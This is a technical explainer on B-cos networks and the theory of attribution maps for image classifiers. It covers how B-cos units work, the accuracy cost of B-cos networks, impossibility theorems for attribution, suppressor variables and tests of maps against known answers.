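For the input $x=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and the weights $w=(1,0)$, the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. With $B=2$ the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and with $B=3$ it would be 1.08. The weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, would give an output of 5 for any $B$. A higher $B$ therefore reduces the output when the weights are poorly aligned with the input, but not when they are perfectly aligned.

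A B-cos unit is non-linear when $B>1$, so a B-cos network does not need ReLUs. Many B-cos networks still use MaxOut, in which two B-cos units with different weights receive the same input and only the larger output goes on to the next layer.

### From one unit to the whole network

A layer consists of many units that share an input. If the rows of $\hat W_j$ are the unit-length weight vectors of layer $j$, the layer multiplies its input $a_j$ by the matrix

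$$\tilde W_j(a_j)=\mathrm{diag}\big(|\cos(a_j,\hat W_j)|^{B-1}\big)\,\hat W_j$$

This is the weight matrix with every row shrunk by its own cosine factor. The next layer multiplies the result by its own matrix, and so on up to the logits:

$$f(x)=\tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x$$

A ReLU network collapses in the same way, but its diagonal entries are either 0 or 1, instead of the factors between 0 and 1 in a B-cos network.

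Row $c$ of $W(x)$ belongs to class $c$. The contribution map multiplies this row by the input, entry by entry:

$$s_c(x)=[W(x)]_c\odot x$$

The entries add up to the class's logit by the definition of matrix multiplication. The displayed map shows the sum of all colour channel values at each pixel.

Programs rarely build $W(x)$ in full. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues note in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) that storing it while the network runs would take prohibitively large arrays. A program can compute the row for one class with a single backward pass from that class's logit, if it treats every cosine factor as a constant. A contribution map therefore takes about as much computation as gradient saliency.

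The derivation can start from any layer, not just the last. Böhle and colleagues also drew maps for units in the middle of a network, and found that some of these units responded to bicycle wheels, red beaks or faces with headgear across changes of colour, size and pose.

### One unit, four sets of numbers

In the example, the cosine factor of 0.6 scales the weights (1, 0) to (0.6, 0). Multiplying these element by element with the input (3, 4) gives a contribution map of (1.8, 0).

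The factor of 0.6 depends on both inputs, however. Increasing the second input turns the vector away from the weights and makes the factor smaller. For positive $x_1$, the unit computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1^2}{\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}}$$

With $r=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}=5$, the true gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=\frac{2x_1}{r}-\frac{x_1^3}{r^3}=0.984,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=-\frac{x_1^2x_2}{r^3}=-0.288$$

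Input times gradient is therefore (2.952, −1.152), which also adds up to 1.8. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives the same two numbers, because the direction of the input, and therefore the gradient, stays the same along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 4). The two methods agree in this way for any network made only of B-cos units.

Deleting the second input by setting it to zero leaves (3, 0), which points in the same direction as the weights, so the output rises to 3. Deleting the first instead leaves (0, 4), which is at right angles to the weights, so the output falls to 0.

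| Method | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution map | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input times gradient; Integrated Gradients from zero | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values, with zero for a missing input | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Output lost when one input is deleted | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The contribution map shows how much of the output came through each input, given the factor that the unit applied in this case. Input times gradient measures how the output responds to a small proportional change in an input. Raising the second input by 1%, for example, lowers the output by about 0.0115. Integrated Gradients takes the rise in output as the inputs go from zero to their present values and divides it among them. Deletion measures what the output would have been without an input. By that measure, the contribution map in this example is right about the first input and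 wrong about the second.

An exact sum therefore doesn't predict the effect of deletion. No map whose entries add up to 1.8 could predict both losses, because the losses add up to 0.6.

The second input lowers the output from a possible 3 to 1.8, but the contribution map gives it a zero. The map therefore does not meet the strict definition of faithfulness in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Similarly, clutter beside an object in a photograph can enter the same filter window and lower the cosine, and with it the score, but may still receive no negative value in the map.

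### Why training aligns the weights

So far nothing makes $W(x)$ look like anything. The readable patterns come from training, and in particular from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. B-cos networks use binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. For a picture of class $y$, the usual form is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(z_y)-\sum_{c\ne y}\log\big(1-\sigma(z_c)\big),\qquad z_c=\frac{f_c(x)}{T}+b$$

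The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each class's score into a separate probability, so the probabilities need not add up to one. $T$ and $b$ are fixed numbers.

The first term of the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises. By contrast, a softmax loss depends only on the gaps between logits, which a network can widen without raising the correct one. An ordinary network could raise the correct logit by enlarging its weights. A B-cos unit's output never exceeds the length of its input, and the network reaches its maximum output only if every unit does, so a B-cos network has to turn its weights towards the inputs instead. No weight vector can match every picture, so Böhle and colleagues expect the weights to settle on patterns specific to a class.

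Two clusters of points in a plane illustrate the effect. The best weights for an ordinary linear classifier describe the border between the clusters, so they change even if only the second cluster moves. With a high $B$, the best weights point at the first cluster wherever the second one lies. Such weights show what a class looks like more than what separates it from neighbouring classes.

To examine why the network scores one class higher than another, a viewer can subtract one class's contribution map from the other's. The result sums exactly to the difference between the two logits. Böhle and colleagues did this for ambiguous images. A single class's map also relates more directly to that class's probability than it would in a softmax network, because with a sigmoid the probability depends only on that class's logit.

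Raising $B$ puts more pressure on the weights to align with the input, but it lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93.8% at $B=1.25$ to 93.2% at $B=2$ and 92.4% at $B=2.5$, while the weights looked more and more like the horse or car in the picture.

Later work complicates this account of why the weights align. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that a batch normalisation layer after a B-cos layer cancels any rescaling of the weights, so the restriction to unit length has no effect there. They dropped the restriction and still obtained good results. In networks with normalisation, the alignment probably comes mostly from the cosine factor and only a little from the upper bound.

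### Biases, normalisation and attention

As in a ReLU network, $W(x)x$ leaves out any biases. Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos networks with biases on CIFAR-10 and examined the gap between the two highest logits. In the networks with batch or instance normalisation, the biases accounted for most of that gap, so a map of the pixels would have missed most of what decided the answer. In a network with position normalisation, the biases even seemed to favour the runner-up.

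They therefore set every bias in their convolutional B-cos networks to zero, but keep the constant $b$ in the loss. For 1,000 classes, $b$ is $\log(1/999)$, or about −6.9, which gives every class a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the network's output is zero. Because $b$ is the same for all classes and all pictures, it can't favour one class over another.

Normalisation layers needed more care. Such a layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

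$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}+\beta$$

Böhle and colleagues removed $\beta$ and treated the division as one more dynamic weight. Subtracting a mean taken from the current image is a linear operation, so it fits into $W(x)$. But the averages that batch normalisation stores during training act as biases, so the researchers stopped subtracting them.

Holding the standard deviation fixed can make the contribution map very different from input times gradient. Suppose every signal in a bias-free network passes through a layer that divides by the current picture's own standard deviation. Doubling all the input values then does not change the logit, so input times gradient adds up to zero, while the contributions still add up to the logit.

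Attention layers are already dynamic linear. For patch $i$, an attention layer computes $\sum_j A_{ij}(X)\,Vx_j$, where $V$ is a learned matrix and $A_{ij}(X)$ is the weight of patch $j$ in the output for patch $i$. If the attention weights $A$ are held fixed, this is a weighted sum of the patches. The map therefore includes each patch's contribution to the sum, but leaves out how the patch changed the distribution of attention among the others. In their vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues replaced only the projection at the end of each attention layer with a B-cos version, because leaving the rest of the attention computation unchanged gave the best results.

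A transformer has no built-in information about where a patch lies, so it adds a learned vector $E$ for each position, called a positional embedding, to the patches $X$. The later layers then compute $W(X+E)=WX+WE$, but the map shows only $WX$, so its entries no longer add up to the logit. Böhle and colleagues report that this did not make their maps less interpretable in practice, and they leave designing a transformer that avoids this problem to future work.

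Bernold and colleagues give some idea of how much a gap like this can affect an explanation, though in a different setting. They built a B-cos image generator that takes a noisy picture, a time step and a text prompt, and they explained its output through the prompt alone. A picture rebuilt from the prompt's contributions was noticeably darker than the real output, so the contributions did not add up to it exactly. They did preserve its pattern. After each colour was rescaled against its complement, the two pictures nearly matched, with a mean squared error of 0.0045 on the sample they show.

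### Drawing the weights as a picture

A B-cos network reads six numbers per pixel instead of three:

$$[\,r,\;g,\;b,\;1-r,\;1-g,\;1-b\,]$$

When each pixel is coded as the usual three numbers, black pixels can't contribute to any logit, just as they drop out of input times gradient, so a network trained to produce high outputs will favour bright regions. In the six-number coding, the values of every pixel add up to 3, and black can contribute as much as white. Mid-grey is still at a disadvantage, because the bound on a unit's output depends on the length of the input vector, which is about 1.73 for black and white but only 1.22 for mid-grey.

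The extra channels also give every colour its own direction. With only three channels, an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red (1, 0, 0). With six, the two become (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which point in clearly different directions. This matters because training controls the direction of the weights but not their length, so a viewer can decode only their direction.

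Böhle and colleagues draw only the pixels with a positive total contribution. For each colour, they divide its weight by the sum of that weight and the weight for its complement. If the weight for $r$ is 0.3 and for $1-r$ is 0.1, the red value is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The length of a pixel's weight vector sets its opacity, and the 0.1% of pixels with the longest vectors are fully opaque.

The result often resembles a cut-out of the object in its natural colours. The colours come from the weights rather than the photograph, and they match because the weights point in the same direction as the pixels. Unlike the contribution map, the picture omits all negative evidence, and a strongly coloured pixel has a long weight vector but not necessarily a large contribution.

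The six-channel colour coding also affects deletion. No colour is coded as six zeros, so painting a region black replaces one signal with another, while setting all six channels to zero gives the network an input that no photograph can contain.

### How the maps differ from gradient saliency

B-cos maps and gradient maps both come from one backward pass and depend on the input image. They differ in three ways. The simplest is that the map from a convolutional B-cos network leaves no bias term unexplained, an advantage shared by ReLU networks without biases.

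B-cos maps also treat the cosine factor as a constant, whereas the gradient differentiates it. This accounts for the difference in the example between $W(x)$, which is (0.6, 0), and the gradient, which is (0.984, −0.288). $W(x)$ equals the gradient in a ReLU network but not in a B-cos network, so running a standard gradient method on a B-cos network will not produce its contribution map.

Finally, B-cos training aligns the weights with the input, which makes the maps readable. Groß and colleagues observe that a ReLU network can be rewritten in a similar way, but that its weights are not generally aligned with the input. Without alignment, an exact sum can still produce the speckled pictures familiar from gradient maps. When Arya and colleagues fine-tuned the same ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with different values of $B$, its localisation score rose from 34% at $B=1$ to 88% at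 $B=2$.

### The price in accuracy

On ImageNet, B-cos networks lose between almost nothing and ten percentage points of accuracy. The table shows some of the results from Böhle and colleagues, and its last column compares each network with its conventional counterpart. An epoch is one pass through the training pictures.

| Network | Epochs | B-cos accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
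| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 90 | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| Largest vision transformer | 90 | 75.1% | −0.7 |

The 0.2-point gap on ResNet-50 is the most favorable result for B-cos among the convolutional networks, and it widened when both versions were given longer and more elaborate training. Böhle and colleagues attribute the loss on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, partly to a training procedure tuned for the conventional version. That is plausible, but no one has yet tuned the procedure for B-cos networks to see whether the loss shrinks.

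Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from removing biases. When the researchers also trained the conventional networks without biases, the differences disappeared, and the B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points more accurate than the conventional one.

### Bright borders and grids

Some networks learned a substitute for biases even after all biases were removed. Every picture has a border, so a network can use it as a constant signal. Böhle and colleagues found a ResNet-18 in which the border contributed strongly to the score of every class. The network then used features of the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps correctly showed a bright border, because the border did supply the score, but a viewer would have learned little from them about what made the network answer "goldfinch".

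Subtracting the average logit of all classes removes what the logits have in common, and the maps for the corrected logits showed the object again. The researchers preferred to fix the training. They suspected that the loss caused the problem, because it pushes the logit of every class but one very low and so rewards evidence against those classes. They changed the target for the wrong classes from 0 to $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With the constant $b$, a logit of exactly zero now meets that target, so the network gains nothing from collecting evidence against a class. The maps of the retrained network concentrated on the object.

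The regular grid pattern in the maps of B-cos ResNets comes from how these networks shrink their feature maps. They apply filters only at every second position (a stride of 2), which misrepresents fine detail, and the distortion carries through to $W(x)$. A grid over the map is a serious nuisance on a chest X-ray, where the signs of disease can be faint.

Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, removed it by applying the filters at every position and then shrinking the result with a layer that first removes detail too fine for the smaller grid. One version blurs the feature map, and others remove the high frequencies directly. They also produce a map for every disease, because a patient may have several at once. Binary cross-entropy suits this because it treats each class separately.

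They say the cleaner maps come without a loss in performance, but their results are mixed. On a set of X-rays labelled for pneumonia, accuracy fell from 80.5% for the plain B-cos network to 79.2% with blurring, compared with 83.5% for the conventional network. On a set with 14 kinds of abnormality, mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks patients with a disease above those without it, fell from 53.5% to 47.8%. Localisation scores rose on some measures and fell on others.

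The grid and the bright border were both part of what the original network computed, so anti-aliasing doesn't correct an inaccurate map. In both cases the researchers built a different network that computes something easier to look at.

### Converting finished networks

Training a B-cos network from scratch wastes the effort that went into existing models. Arya and colleagues based their method, B-cosification, on the finding that a conventional network is already a B-cos network with $B=1$ and biases, apart from implementation details.

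The conversion keeps the ReLUs, because a ReLU is a MaxOut between a unit and zero, and it keeps the weights at their original lengths. To let the first layer read six channels, the conversion assigns half of each old weight to a colour and minus half to its complement. After the usual normalisation (subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation), the complement is exactly the negative of the colour, so the two halves add up to the old result and the network still computes what it did before. The researchers then set $B$ to 2 and all biases to zero in one step and fine-tuned the network. Making these changes gradually did not help enough to justify the extra effort.

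Because the inputs are normalised, pixels of exactly the average colour again drop out of the map.

Averaged over twelve networks, the converted versions were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. Five of the twelve were also more accurate than the conventional networks they came from. Part of that gain probably comes from the additional training, because the ResNet-18 fine-tuned at $B=1$ also improved, from 69.6% to 70.6%. The $B=2$ version reached 71.5%.

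Models that started with high accuracy lost some of it when converted to B-cos networks. A ResNet-50 that had been trained for longer with modern methods dropped from 80.9% to 77.3%. That is higher than the 75.9% that Arya and colleagues use for comparison, but lower than the 79.5% reached by the B-cos ResNet-50 that Böhle and colleagues trained for 600 epochs.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. The maps depended heavily on which score the researchers chose to explain. CLIP's last layer pools information from all parts of the picture, and a map for the similarity between the text and the pooled result was spread widely over the image. Giving more weight to the parts most similar to the text produced much sharper maps. But these maps explain the reweighted score rather than the one CLIP outputs, so their sharpness is little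 evidence of how CLIP reached its score.

### Tracing concepts to pixels

A B-cos map shows where the evidence lies but not what it is. To identify the evidence, *FaCT* splits a trained B-cos network's computation at an intermediate layer by inserting a sparse autoencoder there, without changing the network's weights. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the layer's features as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 entries, called concepts, and at most 8, 16 or 32 of them are active at each position in the feature map. The later layers receive only the features rebuilt from these concepts, so the image can affect the output only through the concepts.

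The autoencoder's encoder has no biases, and the layers above and below it are B-cos layers, so the exact sum holds in two stages:

$$\text{logit}=\sum_k\text{contribution of concept }k,\qquad \text{activation of concept }k=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\text{contribution to concept }k$$

In one example, a concept that responds to the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", and a second map shows which pixels activated it. In another, the network misclassified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, and the ordinary maps for the two classes didn't show why. Breaking the logits down by concept showed that the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs, which the two sports share, contributed to both.

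The rebuilt features only approximate the original ones, so the explanation is exact for the new network that uses them but not for the original B-cos network. The substitution lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. The concepts also have no names. A person looks at the pictures that activate a concept most and decides that it means "jersey", or leaves the naming to a labelling program, and either may be wrong even when the calculations are correct. In a study, 38 volunteers still rated the concepts as easier to interpret than the network's own channels.

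Concept contributions that sum exactly to the output are, in principle, no better at predicting the effect of deletion than pixel contributions that do the same, so the researchers tested deletion separately. When they removed concepts in order of contribution, the top logit fell faster than with orderings from older importance measures. At one layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed just a few concepts, which contributed to every decision regardless of the image.

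## What has been proved about attribution maps

A reader can infer little from the fact that a map's entries add up exactly to the logit. Even a single B-cos unit can have a map that misleads about the effect of deleting part of the input. Researchers have proved stronger results, mostly by constructing two models that differ in some way the reader cares about but get the same map, or two models that make identical predictions but get different maps.

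### Inferring how a model behaves nearby

Suppose a map gives a pixel the value 1, and a reader wants to know whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise the logit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, treat such questions as hypothesis tests. The reader sees only the map and must answer yes or no. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering no when the truth is no. Both refer to the worst case over all models in some class. A reader who ignores the map and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no way of reading the map does better:

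$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

This holds for any attribution method that is complete and linear, if the class of models is moderately rich. A method is linear here if its map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

One pixel with brightness $t$ is enough to show the core of the proof. Take two models:

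$$f_1(t)=2t,\qquad f_2(t)=3t-5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.4)$$

At $t=0.5$ both models output 1, and at a black baseline both output 0, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But brightening the pixel to 0.6 raises the first model's output to 1.2 and lowers the second's to 0.8. A reader who sees only the attribution has to treat the two models alike, so any gain in sensitivity brings an equal loss of specificity. The argument extends to many pixels through models that are sums of one-pixel functions, because a linear method computes each term's attribution separately.

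Roughly, a class is rich enough if its models can behave one way near the picture and another way further away. Neural networks easily can, but linear models cannot, so the theorem doesn't apply to linear models. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient either, because the plain gradient isn't complete. In the example, the gradient is 2 for one model and −2 for the other, which answers the question. Running the model on a brightened copy of the picture would also answer it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends this kind of repeated querying once the question is precise. It also extends the bound to finding spurious features and to working out what change would alter a decision.

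The bound shows that completeness and linearity can't be the reason to trust attribution maps. Maps of ordinary trained networks may still be useful, because the bound concerns the worst model in the class.

### When a gradient is informative

An attribution method that escapes that theorem may still be uninformative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, represent what the user already knows as a class of possible models. The prediction rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. The researchers call an explanation informative if, on some random samples of other inputs, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the models left by the prediction alone.

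By this definition, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. For any finite set of other inputs, one can change a function in a tiny region around the explained input to give it any gradient there, without changing its values at the other inputs. The gradient therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions at those inputs. This is true even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, if they may have tiny wiggles.

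The proof fails if the gradient and its rate of change both have known limits. A different gradient at the input then means different values in a whole neighbourhood, so the explanation becomes informative. Similarly, Shapley values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth, which can isolate every sample point in its own tiny region.

Günther and colleagues prove this for tabular data and leave the implications for image classification to future work. Smilkov and colleagues found that image gradients swing rapidly, which suggests that ordinary networks are closer to the uninformative case. A user who knew that the gradient was stable around a picture could conclude more from the gradient.

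### Do the impossibility theorems cover B-cos maps?

No published proof settles this. Completeness is the easier condition. A B-cos network without biases outputs zero when every input is zero, so its contributions add up to the difference between its output for the image and its output for that all-zero baseline.

It is unclear whether B-cos explanations satisfy linearity as the impossibility theorem defines it. *SIC* (2025), which uses B-cos networks to build a classifier that compares a picture with stored examples, argues that its explanations satisfy both completeness and linearity, but the argument holds $W(x)$ fixed. The theorem treats an attribution method as a rule for a whole class of functions and covers what happens as the picture changes, which changes $W(x)$ too. If two B-cos networks run side by side and a final step adds their logits, their contribution maps do add up. This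 does not show that a single B-cos network computing the same sum would have the same map. No one has shown that B-cos networks with $B=2$ form a rich enough class for the theorem to apply, either.

The underlying problem still affects B-cos maps, as a small example shows. Groß and colleagues code a grey value $s$ as the pair $(s,1-s)$, so mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5). With $B=2$, a unit with weights (1, 0) and a unit with weights (0, 1) both output 0.354 for a mid-grey pixel. With one number per pixel, both maps show 0.354, although brightening the pixel to 0.6 raises the first output to 0.50 and lowers the second to 0.22. The dynamic weights do distinguish the units, since drawn as a picture they would show a white pixel for the first and a black pixel for the second, but adding up the channels discards that information.

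*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, without a baseline, no method can make attributions add up to the output for every function and also give zero to inputs that the function ignores. A constant function is enough to show this. If the output is always 5, the function ignores every input, so each attribution should be zero, but the attributions should also add up to 5.

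The contradiction also arises for networks without biases. They can't output a non-zero constant for all possible inputs, but they can for all photographs. The six channel values of any pixel add up to 3, so a unit with $B=1$ and six equal weights gives the same output whatever the pixel's colour. Its contribution map attributes that output to the pixel, even though changing the pixel's colour can't affect it. The bright borders that Böhle and colleagues found are an example of this in a trained network.

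### Changing the map but not the probabilities

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, drew a drastic conclusion from this. Add any function $g(x)$ of the picture to every logit:

$$\tilde f_i(x)=f_i(x)+g(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla\tilde f_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$$

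The probabilities stay the same for every picture, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. In the husky example, suppose $g$ adds 20 to both logits because of the grass. The husky map is now 5 for the head, 4 for the coat and 23 for the grass, even though the husky's probability is still about 95%.

The result holds for any network with a softmax output. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it on VGG19, a standard convolutional network. The altered network's heatmaps for the logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, but its heatmaps for the probabilities were the same as before.

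An attribution map can depend on parts of the weights that don't affect the predictions, even when nobody has tampered with the network. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the logits equally, so infinitely many final layers have the same softmax loss. The researchers constructed two such layers and explained the same class with layer-wise relevance propagation, which had a localisation score of 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other. Gradient descent on the softmax loss doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because its updates to the class weights sum to zero. The part of the weights that all classes share therefore keeps its initial value unless something else in the training, such as a penalty on large weights, changes it.

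Two methods remove the extra freedom that $g$ introduces. The first is to subtract one class's map from another's, which cancels $g$ and gives a contrastive map. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does this for HiResCAM and proves that the resulting maps no longer have the extra freedom. The second is to train with binary cross-entropy, as is done for B-cos networks. Each probability then depends on one logit through the sigmoid, so two networks with the same probabilities must have the same logits and gradients. Gairola and colleagues found that this loss consistently improved localisation for both B-cos maps and post-hoc methods. Some of the quality of B-cos maps may therefore come from the loss rather than the B-cos units.

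Logit gradients usually show something of the object, which is puzzling if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a logit also roughly measures how typical a picture is of its class. One can read $f_i(x)$ as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over pictures, so its gradient points towards more typical pictures. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, to bring this implicit density closer to that of the real pictures. The gradients became more structured, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the densities apart made the gradients less structured. If they are right, a clear gradient map may show what the network has learned about how a husky looks, which is only loosely related to how it tells huskies from other dogs.

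A related theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), drops the requirement that the models be equivalent. It concerns features that carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do. Equally accurate models can rely on either one. If one model relies more on feature A and another more on feature B, a faithful ranking must differ between the models, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked, so no ranking can also be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. A computer has checked the proof in Lean. The theorem matters most to people who use models to learn about the world, because someone explaining one particular network doesn't need the ranking to hold for others.

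### How some backward rules lose the class

Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation can give nearly the same map for two different classes. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They show that the method essentially recovers part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision.

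The idea is easiest to see in a network with random filters. A filter $w$ passes its ReLU only if $w^{\top}x>0$, that is, if it points at least slightly towards the image patch $x$. The average of all the filters that pass therefore points exactly along $x$:

$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w^{\top}x>0]\big]\;\propto\;\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

In an ordinary gradient, each of these filters has a positive or negative multiplier from the layer above. With random weights, the positive and negative terms cancel, which leaves noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative multipliers, so nothing cancels and the sum approximates the patch. Another class would have different multipliers but about the same average, so its map would look about the same. The filters of a trained network aren't random, so this derivation explains a tendency but doesn't prove that every guided map is free of class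 information.

*When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt and colleagues, covers some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation with a different proof. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) starts from the fact that a rule which counts only positive contributions multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries at each layer. Such matrices pull vectors together. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

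and start with (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another, which are at right angles. One multiplication gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8. The next gives (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.976, and a third gives (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a cosine of 0.997. The proof shows that the cosine keeps rising towards 1 for long chains of such matrices, apart from special cases such as matrices whose columns are at right angles. In the limit, the product has rank 1, which means that it turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. The maps for two classes then differ only in overall brightness.

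The theorem describes the limit as the number of layers grows, so a shallow network may keep some class information. It also doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, whose matrices can have negative entries. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both methods under milder assumptions. The rank-1 proof doesn't cover B-cos maps either, because the cosine factors are never negative but the weights they multiply can be. Randomisation experiments test directly for the loss of class information.

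### Pixels that cancel noise

The last problem arises even in a linear model with a perfect explanation. Let pixel $a$ contain a signal $s$ plus noise $d$, and let pixel $b$ contain only the noise:

$$a=s+d,\qquad b=d$$

Suppose pixel $a$ is the signal $s$ plus noise $d$, and pixel $b$ is the noise alone. The best model computes $a-b=s$, so its weights are (1, −1). With $s=3$ and $d=2$, the pixels are 5 and 2, and input times gradient gives 5 and −2. Pixel $b$ gets a substantial attribution, although on its own it contains no information about the signal. Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014. Later papers call the noise a distractor and a pixel like $b$ a suppressor.

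The weight on $b$ can even be larger in magnitude than the weight on $a$. If $b$ contains only a tenth of the noise, the model has to multiply it by −10 to cancel the noise in $a$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general solution. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), by Kindermans and colleagues, concludes that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. In photographs, suppressors could include the lighting, the weather or an object in front of the one to be classified, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024).

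The map in this example is faithful, since the model does use $b$. It misleads only a reader who takes a large value to mean that the pixel contains evidence about the class. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate from data how each input varies with the signal and multiply the weights by that pattern. If the signal and the noise are independent, the pattern here is (1, 0), and the corrected map assigns all of the attribution to $a$. This map shows which pixel contains information about the signal but omits the model's use of $b$.

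Böhle and colleagues reply that B-cos training changes which weights are best. They say a B-cos network aligns its weights with the relevant patterns during training, rather than having to learn the patterns afterwards as Kindermans and colleagues do, so the weights themselves can serve as the explanation. Their evidence is the example of two clusters in a plane, where a high $B$ makes the weights point at a cluster regardless of the distractors.

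The reply works only in part for the two noisy pixels. With $s=3$, a B-cos unit with $B=2$ and weights proportional to (1, −1) outputs 1.5 without noise but only 0.84 when $d=2$, because the noise lengthens the input and lowers the cosine. Training to raise the output would favour weights closer to (1, 0). But when $d=2$ and there is no signal, a unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 1.41, while the (1, −1) unit correctly outputs zero. Alignment can therefore reduce the weight on the suppressor, $b$, but the unit then responds to noise. If accuracy requires the subtraction, a deep B-cos network may still learn it, and $b$ will appear in its map.

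The largest recent test of suppressors in images didn't include B-cos networks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it was at most a suppressor. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained with the clue relied on it. Their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the test watermarks no longer depended on the class.

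The maps barely reflected the difference. Under all three conditions, five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, typically gave the watermark's area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that measure, and whether it had been a clue or a suppressor in training explained 2% to 3%.

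Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. When they inverted the colour code so that dark pixels had the large numbers but the picture stayed the same, the watermark's share of the attribution fell below average for some methods. This is consistent with methods that multiply by the input. The six-channel code of B-cos networks should reduce this effect, but it does not address suppressors.

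These results show that a bright watermark in a map is poor evidence that the network learned to use it as a clue. They don't prove that the maps were unfaithful, because the researchers used absolute values, which merge evidence for and against a class, and because a watermark can affect the logits of a network that never saw one in training.

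## Tests of maps against known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph and an ordinary network, so researchers test maps in cases where they know part of the answer. For example, they may destroy what the network learned and check that the map changes, or put the evidence for a class in one corner of the image and check that the map highlights it. Every such test assumes something about what a correct map looks like, and a method can fail because that assumption is wrong.

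### Scrambling the network's weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map, replaced the weights of the network's top layer (nearest the logits) with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then repeated this for each layer down to the bottom, leaving the layers above randomised. On Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those pictures. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

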